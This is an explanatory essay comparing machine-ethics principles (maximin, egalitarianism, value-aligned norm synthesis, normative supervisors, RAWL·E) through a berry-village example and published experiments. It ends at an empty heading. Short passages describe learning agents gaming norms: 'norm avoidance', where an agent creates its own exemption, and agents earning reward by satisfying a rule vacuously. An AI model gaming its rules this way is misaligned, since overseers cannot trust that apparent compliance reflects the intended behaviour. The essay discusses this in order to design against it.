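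In a 1974 article, Rawls wrote that the principle was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Applying the minimum to a single decision about throwing a berry is therefore an adaptation of his idea. A norm about who gets food is closer to what he had in mind, especially in a village where berries are the whole economy. The adaptation may be a good principle, but it needs its own defence, because Rawls argued for the difference principle by asking which institutions people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and an agent with a spare berry is not choosing institutions.

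People often object that maximin can demand large sacrifices for a tiny gain, as in the earlier case of D's illness. Suppose that a fourth norm would give A, B and C 20 berries each and D 4.9. Maximin still ranks the giving norm higher because D gets 5 under that norm, although under the fourth norm D would get only a tenth of a berry less and the others would get 36 more between them. Rawls answered that he did not intend the principle for such abstract possibilities, because under just institutions large gains for some would normally improve the position of the worst-off too. A program will apply the formula to any numbers it is given, whether or not that assumption holds.

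The 2024 survey reports a different objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that maximin is too averse to risk. Suppose one gamble offers a 70% chance of gaining £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30, for an average gain of £61. Another offers equal chances of gaining and losing £10, for an average of zero. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is a loss of £10 rather than £30. This is an objection to maximin as a rule for one person choosing under uncertainty, but not directly to giving priority to the worst-off member of a group. Rawls avoided calling his principle "maximin" partly to keep these two ideas separate. A designer who writes "maximise the minimum" has to specify whether "minimum" refers to the worst-off member or the worst possible outcome.

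### The distance from equality

For the egalitarian formula, Woodgate and Ajmeri cite a 2018 article by Reuben Binns on fairness in machine learning. According to their survey, Binns starts from the idea that people are equal in some fundamental sense and recommends correcting certain forms of inequality. The formula is stricter because it counts every departure from the average, whatever the cause.

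The table contains the standard counterexample to the egalitarian formula. Pooling gets a perfect equality score of 0, but every agent is worse off under pooling than under giving, including D, who gets 4.5 berries instead of 5. Destroying the entire harvest would also score 0. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Some egalitarians reply that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters. That is a reasonable position, but a program that uses only the egalitarian formula cannot weigh equality against anything else.

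The formula also misses some changes in inequality. If A gives one berry to B under the keeping norm, the shares become 11, 11, 8 and 2, which most people would call slightly more equal. The distance stays at 12, because A moves one berry closer to the average and B moves one further away. The Gini index, which compares every pair of members and runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, falls from 0.25 to 0.23. Two programs designed to reduce inequality could therefore differ on whether this gift counts as an improvement, depending on which measure they use.

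One wrong word in a principle can change what a program chooses. The first version of the survey *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) has a passage that describes an egalitarian rule as "maximizing disparity" between people. The final version has "minimising". A human reader would guess the intended meaning, but a program that followed the first wording would choose keeping instead of pooling.

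### What the well-being score measures

A berry is rarely worth the same to everyone, so suppose that each doubling of an agent's berries adds one unit of well-being. Going from 2 berries to 4 is then worth as much as going from 6 to 12, and an agent's well-being is the base-2 logarithm of the number of berries it has.

| Norm | Sum at one unit per berry | Sum at one unit per doubling |
|---|---|---|
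| Keep what you gather | 32 | 10.9 |
| Give to anyone below 5 | 29 | 11.3 |
| Pool everything | 18 | 8.7 |

Giving now has the highest sum, although nobody's share of berries has changed. Maximin and the egalitarian principle select the same norms as before.

The formulas also require different comparisons between members' well-being. The sum requires comparing members' gains but not their levels of well-being. If D gets more than twice as much well-being from each berry as the others do, giving has the highest sum even at one unit per berry. But if D has a cheerful temperament worth 10 extra units under every norm, all three sums rise by 10 and their order stays the same.

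These 10 units do matter for maximin, however, because D is then no longer the worst-off under any norm that leaves shares unequal. The minimum becomes 8 under keeping, where C is now worst-off, and 7 under giving, so maximin would select keeping. The egalitarian formula depends on comparing both gains and levels.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of well-being between people are value judgements, which no observation can verify. The problem hardly arises in a simulation, because the designer gives all the agents the same scale. It does arise when agents act on behalf of people, because nobody can put people's well-being on a common scale just by defining one.

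The designer also has to decide what well-being consists of. Woodgate and Ajmeri's 2022 version lists several answers from the philosophical literature, including pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, income and assets, and the ability and resources to do certain things. The choice can change who counts as worst-off. Suppose C is ill and needs 8 berries to do what D can do with 4. Under the giving norm, C has 7 berries and D has 5. D is worse off if well-being is measured in berries, but C is worse off if it is measured by what each agent can do, in which case the program should be sending food to C.

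### Who counts, and what will happen

In the 2025 paper, n is the number of living agents, so an agent's death can improve both the minimum and the distance from equality. If D starves under the keeping norm, the remaining agents have 12, 10 and 8 berries. The minimum rises from 2 to 8, and the distance from equality falls from 12 to 4. Only the sum gets worse, from 32 to 30. If the designer kept D in the calculation with a well-being of 0, the minimum would instead fall from 2 to 0 and the distance would rise from 12 to 15.

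People outside the system can drop out of the calculation in the same way, like the households that pay more when trading agents collude.

Every figure in the village table is also a prediction. Pooling does badly because effort falls. If effort did not fall, each agent would get 8 berries, and pooling would have the highest minimum, perfect equality, and a sum tied with keeping for the highest. Maximin favours pooling over giving when the harvest is above 20. At exactly 20, pooling gives each agent 5 berries, as much as D gets under the giving norm. Two designers who both accept maximin could therefore choose different norms because one expects the harvest to fall by a quarter and the other by half.

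Predicting single actions in detail can be harder still. If each of four agents has five possible actions, there are 625 combinations at every step and about 9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences over ten steps. Woodgate and Ajmeri list the amount of computation among the main difficulties of judging actions by their consequences, along with deciding which long-term effects to include. Comparing three norms takes less work because the designer needs only one forecast for each, but each forecast has to account for how agents will respond to the norm.

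Applying a principle over many decisions can also produce a different result from the one it aims at in each decision. Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, reports simulations in which a group makes a collective decision at every step by applying an ethical principle to its members' preferences. Maximin was best at maximising payoffs, although it judges each decision by one member alone, and egalitarianism was best at distributing resources fairly. The results were preliminary, so they are better evidence that such mismatches can occur than that maximin generally raises payoffs.

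### The 21 principles in the survey

Computer scientists have tried many approaches besides the sum, the minimum and the distance from equality. For the 2024 survey, Woodgate and Ajmeri searched the literature three times between 2022 and 2024 and reviewed 81 papers. They arranged the principles in a tree with 21 entries, counting the three main branches.

| Branch | Principles on it |
|---|---|
| Deontology (duties, rights and rules) | Egalitarianism, with versions for harms, opportunity, luck and autonomy; proportionalism, with libertarian and desert-based versions; Kantian ethics |
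| Virtue ethics (character) | No subdivisions |
| Consequentialism (outcomes) | Utilitarianism, with act, hedonic act and rule versions; maximin; envy-freeness; the doctrine of double effect; do no harm; do no instrumental harm |

Several of these principles need more information than the agents' final shares. Proportionalism ties what members receive to what they contribute. Its libertarian version would favour "keep what you gather", since each agent receives what it picked. The desert-based version discounts luck, so if D gathers little only because it is short, D deserves more than 2 berries. To apply this version, a program would need information on why each agent's harvest was large or small. Envy-freeness requires that no agent prefers another's share to its own. If all four agents just want as many berries as possible, only pooling satisfies it.

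The tree puts egalitarianism under deontology and maximin under consequentialism, even though both formulas turn a list of outcomes into a score. Woodgate and Ajmeri take a version of egalitarianism from the philosopher Jan-Christoph Heilinger that fits better under deontology. In this version, equality means that people can deal with each other on an equal footing. If A and B gave C and D equal shares but could cancel them at any time, the egalitarian formula would show perfect equality, but the four would not be equal in Heilinger's sense.

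Utilitarianism is the most common principle in the survey's overview tables, which list 47 works that mention it, compared with 12 each for maximin and egalitarianism, 3 for do no harm and 2 for envy-freeness. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggested in 2022 that this may be because utilitarianism is so well known. It also suits existing optimisation methods because it gives a program a number to maximise. Neither explanation makes utilitarianism more likely to be right. The tables list 40 works under deontology, many of which also appear under utilitarianism. Much of the research that mentions deontology does not specify which kind, so a programmer has little to implement.

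The survey contains no work in which a machine learned maximin or egalitarianism purely from observing behaviour. In every implementation it lists, the designers supplied at least part of the principle, sometimes combining it with learning from data. However, Woodgate and Ajmeri read only work in English, looked at only the first five pages of search results and followed citations from there. They also left out principles from Confucian, Hindu, Islamic and other traditions because these would need their own taxonomies.

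### Duties, rights and character

Suppose the village has no giving norm, and the shares end up at 9, 8, 7 and 5 because D steals its extra three berries at night. All three formulas give this outcome the same score as giving, because they use only the final shares. A rule against taking what others have picked would distinguish theft from giving, but to apply it, a program needs a record of who picked each berry and whether the owner agreed to give it up.

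Other rules depend on intentions. The doctrine of double effect permits an action that causes harm only if the action itself is good or neutral, the agent intends the good effect, the harm is not a means to it, and the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. For example, A might divert a stream to water its own bushes and dry out D's patch as a side effect, or A might dry out the patch so that D has to work for A in order to eat. The doctrine can permit only the first, even if D loses the same number of berries in both cases. Kant's ethics also depends on an agent's reasons, as in the generalisation test for theft.

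Woodgate and Ajmeri note that rules can become very long as they gain exceptions, and that they can also conflict. A ban on taking berries may need an exception for starvation, and then a limit on that exception for agents that could have picked their own. If the village has both a duty to feed the starving and a ban on theft, someone has to decide which takes priority.

Virtue ethics is even harder to express as a score, because it judges an agent's character, and the same act can come from generosity or from a wish to impress. One approach in the survey, by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, represents traits and the emotion of admiration in formal logic. An agent that admires others' behaviour often enough acquires the trait behind it. This lets a program work with virtue, but it also brings back the problem of choosing whom to copy.

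A program can apply an ethical rule by first removing every norm that violates it and then using a formula to rank the norms that remain. If the rule were instead included in the score as a penalty of 10 for each theft, a theft that raised the rest of the score by 11 would still increase the total, so the rule would no longer forbid theft. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but then a norm that led to one theft a year would score the same as a norm that led to a thousand.

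## How can a designer choose and enforce ethical norms in advance?

Once a designer can score norms, they must still pick norms that work together and get agents to follow them. Unlike the early work on social laws, more recent methods score norms on moral values such as fairness and use optimisation software to search for them.

### Choosing a compatible set of norms

The designer supplies a list of candidate norms, the conflicts between them, a ranking of values, and a score for how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. The program returns the set of compatible norms that best fits the ranking.

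Suppose the berry village cares about fairness and output and has three candidate norms. The scores are invented and run from −1 to 1.

| Norm | Fairness | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Share surplus | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Keep what you gather | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Let bushes regrow | 0 | +0.3 |

An agent cannot both share its surplus and keep everything, so the first two norms conflict. If output has weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, sharing scores 0.8(1 − w) − 0.2w = 0.8 − w, keeping everything scores 1.1w − 0.5, and letting bushes regrow scores 0.3w.

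| Weight on output | Share surplus | Keep what you gather | Let bushes regrow | Best compatible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.09 | Share, regrow |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Share, regrow |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | Share, regrow |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | Keep, regrow |

The regrowth norm conflicts with no other norm and has a positive score in every row, so the program always includes it. Sharing and keeping tie when 0.8 − w = 1.1w − 0.5, which gives w = 1.3/2.1, or about 62%. Above that, the village switches from sharing to keeping. Between 50% and 62%, output ranks above fairness but sharing still scores higher than keeping, so the ranking alone does not determine which norm is chosen.

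Three norms allow only six compatible sets, counting the empty one, and a designer could compare them by hand. Twenty norms have more than a million subsets. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, therefore write the problem as a binary integer program, a standard form that commercial solvers accept. Each norm gets a variable x, which is 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 if it is not. With equal weights, the village's program is to maximise

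0.30 x_share + 0.05 x_keep + 0.15 x_regrow

subject to x_share + x_keep ≤ 1. A similar constraint stops the program from choosing both a general norm and a special case of it, such as "share surplus" and "share surplus with D", which would count the same benefit twice.

The program adds up the scores of the chosen norms, so each norm counts the same whichever others are chosen with it. But how much good a norm does often depends on the other norms. A fine for theft, for instance, achieves little unless another norm requires someone to look for thieves.

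### How to score a norm

*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) presented an earlier method that took the values each norm supports as given. Every norm supported at least one value and could not harm any, so adding a norm always raised the total support for values. Only a budget and conflicts between norms limited how many could be chosen.

Serramia and colleagues derive the scores from judgements about actions, and they allow negative ones. For each value, somebody judges how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (p) and how praiseworthy it is to skip it (s), both on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean blame. The two judgements may not both be positive or both be negative. The score of a norm about that action is then:

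- Obligation: (p − s)/2
- Permission: k(p − s)/2, where the designer picks k between 0 and 1
- Prohibition: (s − p)/2

The formulas follow a traditional view in ethics that a value supports an obligation if the action is good to perform and bad to skip, and supports a prohibition if the reverse holds. An obligation to share would score 0.8 on fairness if sharing deserved praise of 0.9 and failing to share deserved blame of −0.7. If nobody could be blamed for keeping their berries, s would be 0 and the score would drop to 0.45. The formula therefore gives less support to obligations that demand more than people think anyone owes. A permission's score always has the same sign as the matching obligation's but is closer to zero, and a low k makes the program favour obligations and prohibitions over permissions.

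In the running example from Serramia and colleagues' paper, agents in a game find litter on their way somewhere. They can clean it up, which is civil but slow, or kick it aside, which is quick but uncivil. Civility ranks above timeliness. To turn the ranking into weights, the paper gives the lowest value a weight of 1 and each higher value a weight one greater than the sum of the weights below it, so timeliness has a weight of 1 and civility a weight of 2.

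| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in your way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter you see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter out of your way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only one of these norms can be in force at a time, and the program picks the first. But the doubling is a convention. Serramia and colleagues say that no universal rule exists for turning ranks into weights, and other weights that still rank civility above timeliness can lead to different choices. If civility counted less than 1.25 times as much as timeliness, every norm would score below zero, and the best choice would be to have none. If it counted more than five times as much, agents would have to clean up everything in sight.

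Anyone with the table can work this out in a few minutes, which is an advantage of the method. Someone who objects to a number can change it and see whether the result changes. In the berry village, the owner of A and B might say that keeping what you gather is fair, because each agent gets what it worked for, and score it +0.5 on fairness instead of −0.5. The village would then switch to keeping once output carried about 27% of the weight instead of 62%. The arithmetic can't determine which score is right, but it shows that the choice of score affects when the village switches.

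### When the scores come from a survey

Serramia and colleagues assume the designer already knows the society's values. They use the 2017 European Values Study, a large opinion survey, to show where the numbers might come from. They ask whether policymakers in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and divorce where it is justified.

The two values are religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the share who did not. Serramia and colleagues score adoption under religion by taking religious respondents' average answer on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They use non-religious respondents' answers to score it under permissiveness.

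| | Religious: share and judgement | Non-religious: share and judgement | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31%, 0.44 | 69%, 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Albania | 72%, −0.64 | 28%, −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 22%, −0.09 | 78%, 0.12 | 0.07 |

The method recommends permitting adoption in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting it in Albania. It gives the same recommendations for divorce.

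The values don't affect the result of this calculation. Sweden's score is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61, which weights each group's average answer by the group's size. The sum is therefore the average answer of all respondents, apart from any who skipped a question, and an ordinary opinion poll would have given the same result. The program recommends prohibiting adoption in Albania because the average Albanian respondent disagreed that homosexual couples make equally good parents.

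This makes the method descriptive in the sense used here, even though it uses the vocabulary of moral values. Like copying, it needs a bridge premise, in this case that a society ought to have the norms its members approve of, and it faces the same objections. The value labels are also doubtful. In Albania, adoption scores −0.58 under "permissiveness", which is odd because a negative score means condemnation. The figure reflects the opinions of non-religious Albanians, which need not follow from permissiveness.

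Serramia and colleagues present the survey only as an illustration and say that the general method does not depend on these assumptions. That is fair, since a designer could instead take the scores from a principle, such as by scoring each norm on what it does for the worst-off agent. Whose values to rank is a separate question, but even with an agreed ranking, someone must still judge the actions.

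### Simulating a society under each norm

A designer can also measure a norm's effects. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, argue that a norm's support for a value has to be assessed empirically, by the norm's outcomes. They build on *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which represents values as preferences and uses these to compute how well a norm aligns with a value. The designer simulates the society under a candidate set of norms, scores the final state, and repeats this for other sets.

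Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, first tried this on a toy tax system. It has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, ten of whom always try to evade tax. In each round, agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the system pays it all back out. An agent's tax rate and payout depend on which fifth of the wealth ranking it is in. The system catches evaders with a probability capped at 50% and makes them pay the tax plus a fine.

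Twelve numbers define the norms: five tax rates, five payout shares, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. Testing just ten values for each could mean up to a trillion combinations, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations, keeps those that score well, blends them to make new ones and repeats. They score each combination by averaging the results of 500 simulations of ten rounds each.

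They optimise for two values separately. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index of wealth. Fairness is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth.

| Norms optimised for | Equality score | Fairness score | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | Chance of catching an evader | Fine on top of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 44% | 61% |
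| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% | 45% | 56% |

Under the equality norms, the Gini index falls from about 0.33 to 0.025, but only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and some become the richest agents in the society. The fairness norms put more than 96% of evaders in the poorest fifth and also lower the Gini index to 0.20. A designer would have struggled to guess from a table of scores that pursuing equality harms fairness in this model, while pursuing fairness helps equality somewhat.

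In the 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra also optimise for the product of the two scores, which is high only if both scores are high. The best norms reach a product of 0.66, about what two scores of 0.81 would give. These norms rely more on fines, which rise to 77%, because only evaders pay them.

The fairness norms rely less on fines, but they leave most law-abiding agents poorer than before. They take most of the wealth of the upper groups, where undetected evaders accumulate, and redirect it to the middle. The poorest fifth receives 2% of the common fund, although at least 30 of its 40 members are honest, since the society has only ten evaders. These norms do badly by the maximin principle, but the fairness formula depends only on where the evaders are in the wealth distribution. A simulation measures outcomes accurately but still optimises whatever formula the designer wrote, and Montes and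 Sierra state that the designer decides what a value means.

They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, to check which norms are responsible for a result. To find a norm's share, they switch it on and off alongside every combination of the other norms and take a weighted average of the difference it makes. In the equality system, taxation gets 0.50 of a total improvement of about 0.62 and fines get 0.01, so a designer could drop the fines and lose very little equality. In the fairness system, the payout rule, detection and fines each get between 0.41 and 0.46, and taxation gets only 0.19. Unlike the sum in the integer program, the Shapley value takes account of how norms work together.

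The simulated agents never react to the norms. Honest agents pay a 72% tax every round as readily as a 1% tax, and evaders keep evading however often they pay the fine. Montes and Sierra made this choice to keep the example simple, and their method allows for agents that make decisions. But a model without such reactions could easily lead a designer to pick the wrong norm, as the village would if it ignored how pooling affects effort.

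### Making a learning agent comply

An agent trained by trial and error pursues its reward, and writing down a list of norms won't change that. One way to enforce the norms is to restrict what the agent can do. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a "normative supervisor" attached to an already trained agent. At each step, the supervisor turns the current situation into a list of facts, adds the norms as logical rules, and runs a theorem prover to find which actions the norms forbid. The agent then takes the action it values most among those that remain.

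Suppose E has learned that taking C's berry is worth 5, picking its own is worth 3 and waiting is worth 0. A supervisor with a rule against theft removes the first option, so E picks its own berry. If every option breaks a norm, the supervisor recommends the one that violates the least of the norm set.

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can typically hold but still give way to an exception. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains why norms need this with an example from traffic law. A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right at one if this is safe. The ban is a defeasible rule, and the permission is a "defeater", which blocks the ban without obliging anyone to turn. The program also needs constitutive norms that human drivers apply without noticing, such as "turning right counts as proceeding"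 and "moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe". Without the first, the program could not infer that the permission is an exception to the ban.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player can score points by eating ghosts. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one may eat only one of them. Because the norms are separate from what the agent has learned, the researchers could switch between such rules without retraining the agent. The supervisor also logs each violation and its circumstances.

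Even the vegan rule is harder to enforce than it looks, because a ghost can run into Pac-Man. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which rebuilds the supervisor with a different kind of logic program, adds a rule that Pac-Man must not stop where a ghost could move into it. Even with this rule, Pac-Man may eat a ghost. A supervisor of this kind checks only the next action, so an agent can obey it at every step and still reach a corner with no permitted way out.

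An agent trained with the norms in force can learn to avoid such situations. In his own paper, Neufeld uses the supervisor to judge actions during training. The agent chooses freely, but it receives a punishment if the theorem prover can show that the norms forbid the action. The agent keeps separate estimates of its future game score and its future punishments. It can combine them in a weighted sum, or put compliance first and consider the score only among actions that comply equally well. On a simplified Pac-Man, both approaches produced the same best behaviour, and the size of the punishment made no difference. However, changing the norms usually means training the agent again.

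Rewarding compliance instead of punishing violations can backfire. On AIhub, Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld discuss the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In classical logic, a car satisfies this rule whenever no pedestrians are there. An agent rewarded each time it satisfied the rule could earn more by driving slowly on empty roads. Their restraining bolts therefore punish violations.

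The newer version ranks the norms and calculates how large the punishments must be. If the agent learns the best possible behaviour, it provably violates norms as little as possible, starting with the highest-ranked. However, that behaviour is much easier to learn on a small grid than on a real road. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once, when it had no other way out, and later took a safe route although a dangerous one offered more resources. The designer can also deactivate or reactivate individual norms.

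Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present an algorithm that checks whether an agent's learned policy meets obligations the designer has stated in logic, and another that modifies the policy if it does not. They demonstrate both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' policies.

### A pipeline with several advisers

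In all these systems, somebody has to write the norms and their exceptions in logic. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which Benoît Alcaraz presented in Luxembourg in March 2026, tries to reduce that work. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, trains a learning agent under the supervision of several advisers, each representing a stakeholder. It builds on an older system in which the stakeholders include the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement.

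The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, a taxi might have the norm "do not stop on the road". One adviser might argue that a passenger is ill, which would suspend the norm. Another might reply that an ambulance is right behind, which would restore it. The program represents these arguments as a graph in which some attack others, and uses the graph to determine whether the norm applies. A reader can then see which argument led to the result. The agent still learns by trial and error, which works better than pure logic in large and uncertain environments. Alcaraz tests the system in several versions of a small taxi world.

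People often can't list every reason that would suspend or restore a norm, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts such reasons from the advisers' past decisions. This saves labour, but it reintroduces the copying of observed behaviour. If an adviser has always excused tall agents from sharing, the algorithm can state that exception clearly without testing whether it is fair.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms in a way that resembles reward hacking. Suppose the sharing norm exempts any agent that has only one berry left at sunset. A could eat its other berries in the afternoon and owe nothing, and a supervisor that checks actions against the norms would find no violation. Alcaraz proposes ways to mitigate this, and his tests distinguish exceptions the agent brings about from those with another cause. The distinction matters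 because an agent with one berry after a bad day has a good claim to the exemption.

### Situations the designer did not foresee

Choosing norms in advance works best when the designer knows who will take part and what can happen. Montes and Sierra note that this approach cannot properly regulate open systems, where agents come and go and the norms may have to change with them. As an alternative, they mention revising norms while the system runs, for instance with a program that detects conflicts and updates the rules. The designer then has less opportunity to check the norms before they take effect.

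Unforeseen events can also make well-chosen scores wrong. The village gave "let bushes regrow" a fairness score of 0, assuming that everyone picks from bushes. Suppose the bushes do badly one year while the trees bear plenty of fruit. Only C and D depend on bushes, so the norm now costs them food and costs A and B nothing. If its fairness score fell to −0.6, its total at equal weights would be −0.15 and the program would drop it. But the program ran before the harvest, when the score was still 0, so it kept the norm.

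The supervisor would not detect this either, because it can check only the facts that the designer gave it labels for. If no label records who is going hungry, no rule can refer to hunger. Neufeld and colleagues used their log of violations to write better norms, which is a sensible way to find mistakes in Pac-Man. In the village, the log would be empty because C and D would be obeying the norm.

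## Can agents learn fairer norms by applying a principle themselves?

When the bushes failed in the last example, the village kept a norm that left C and D with less food, because the designer had scored it before the harvest. Agents that checked for themselves who was worst off could have responded without waiting for new norms. Woodgate and colleagues built agents of this kind for their berry-picking simulation and called the method RAWL·E, after John Rawls. A RAWL·E agent learns by trial and error, and it rewards itself for raising the well-being of the worst-off agent and punishes itself for failing to. Woodgate and colleagues expected norms of sharing to emerge without a designer writing them or agents copying them.

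### One decision, step by step

A neural network called the interaction module chooses the agent's actions. It estimates the total reward the agent can expect after each action, given what the agent observes, including every agent's well-being. Well-being is the number of days an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. With the settings printed in the paper, each berry adds ten days.

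Suppose A has 40 days left, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. A is carrying a berry and throws it to D.

1. Before the throw, A's ethics module finds the lowest well-being in the group, which is D's 10 days.
2. After the throw, A has 30 days and D has 20, ignoring the day that passes. The lowest well-being is now 20.
3. The minimum has risen, so the ethics module issues a self-directed sanction of +0.4.
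4. The interaction module adds this to the ordinary reward for throwing a berry, which is 0.5, and learns from the total. Adding a term to the reward in this way is called reward shaping.

Woodgate and colleagues compare RAWL·E agents with baseline agents that have the same kind of network but no ethics module. The table shows what each kind of agent would earn in A's position.

| A's choice | Baseline agent | RAWL·E agent |
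|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throw it to D | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The baseline agent earns 0.5 more by eating than by throwing, while the RAWL·E agent earns 0.5 more by throwing. Sanctions account for 0.8 of this 1.0 shift towards throwing. The other 0.2 arises because Woodgate and colleagues lowered some of the RAWL·E agents' ordinary rewards, so that these agents would not do better just by having more reward to collect. RAWL·E agents therefore get only 0.8 for eating, which makes sharing a little more attractive.

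In the paper's algorithm, an agent receives −0.4 if the minimum falls, but in the description of the experiment, it receives −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum and did something else. The second rule is much more demanding. Eating a berry doesn't change anyone's well-being, because a berry counts for ten days whether A is carrying it or has eaten it. So under the first rule, A could eat without a penalty and earn 0.8, almost as much as the 0.9 for helping. The first rule would also punish D for getting hungrier on a day when it found no food.

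The size of the sanction doesn't depend on how much the minimum changes, so raising the minimum by one day earns the same 0.4 as raising it by ten. Ties cause another problem. If C and D both have 10 days left, throwing a berry to D leaves C at 10, so the minimum doesn't change. Because no single throw could raise the minimum, A isn't punished for eating, and A earns 0.8 for eating but 0.5 for throwing. A would therefore help one starving neighbour but not two who are equally starving. Exact ties may have been rare in the simulation, and a designer could fix the problem by also counting how many agents are at the minimum.

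### How a habit becomes a norm

The norms module records what the agent does as if–then rules, such as "if your health is high, you have a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low, throw a berry". It gives each rule a fitness score:

fitness = number of times used × reward × (decay rate)^age

Every ten steps, the module discards the least fit rules if it has stored too many. A rule enters a shared list of norms once all four agents have it in their records, which meets the usual 90% threshold.

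The algorithm never uses this list to choose an action. A RAWL·E agent throws a berry because its network predicts a high reward, and it would do the same if no other agent had the habit. The agents don't punish each other for keeping berries. The habit counts as a norm under the behavioural definition, but it lacks the mutual expectations that Bicchieri's account requires. Agents trained on the same rewards tend to form the same habits, so agreement among all four doesn't show that the norm spread from one to another. If E joined them without an ethics module, their norm would give it no reason to share.

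RAWL·E agents used norms of sharing more often than baseline agents. In the full version of the paper, the average number of uses was 26.6, compared with 14.6 for baseline agents, in one scenario and 41.9, compared with 26.3, in the other, although Woodgate and colleagues report small effect sizes for both. The norms also had higher fitness, but the number of uses is the better measure because fitness includes the reward, which is larger for a RAWL·E agent that helps.

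The sharing norms of RAWL·E agents also covered a wider range of circumstances. After Woodgate and colleagues combined similar rules, one of the norms was "if your health is high, throw a berry". This norm is cruder than the principle behind it because it doesn't consider whether the recipient needs the berry, so a newcomer that copied only the norm might feed B while D starved.

### Results in two scenarios

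Woodgate and colleagues tested both kinds of society in two scenarios, using 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. One scenario is the small grid with tall and short agents described earlier. In the other, each agent can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

| Average | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E | Tall and short: baseline | Tall and short: RAWL·E |
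|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being (days) | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being (days) | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Length of episode (steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

In the allotments, the ethics module halved inequality and raised the well-being of the worst-off agent by about half. Total well-being rose by 16%. (The paper's text misprints the baseline total as 20.60. The 51.50 in its table matches the reported effect size.) The increases in berries eaten were not statistically significant, either for the total or for the agent that ate least. Societies survived less than one step longer, an effect that Woodgate and colleagues call negligible.

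The differences were smaller between tall and short agents. Woodgate and colleagues suggest this is because the agents had less space and had to get around each other to reach berries.

A throw only moves ten days of life from one agent to another, so the rise in total well-being must have come from something else, such as agents gathering more berries or dying later. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

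Woodgate and colleagues appear to have averaged the 2,000 episodes at each time step and then compared the 50 steps, rather than comparing the episodes. Their captions describe the well-being data roughly this way, and it would explain which results they found significant. Every agent starts an episode having eaten nothing, so the number of berries eaten varies greatly between early and late steps, which can hide a difference between societies. If they had compared 2,000 independent episodes, the worst-off agent's 19% gain, from 3.79 to 4.50 berries, would be almost nine standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The gain may therefore be real. By the same reasoning, the effect on minimum well-being, about three standard deviations, shows that the averages differed consistently over time, but it doesn't reliably show how much one village differs from another.

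Some of the printed settings also cannot have produced these results. The average episode ended early in both scenarios, which happens only if all four agents die. But an agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps without eating. Even at 0.1 per step, the fastest loss Woodgate and colleagues say they tried, an unfed agent would reach step 50. This discrepancy doesn't obviously favour either society, but anyone who wants to reproduce the experiment should start from the published code.

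### What the comparison leaves open

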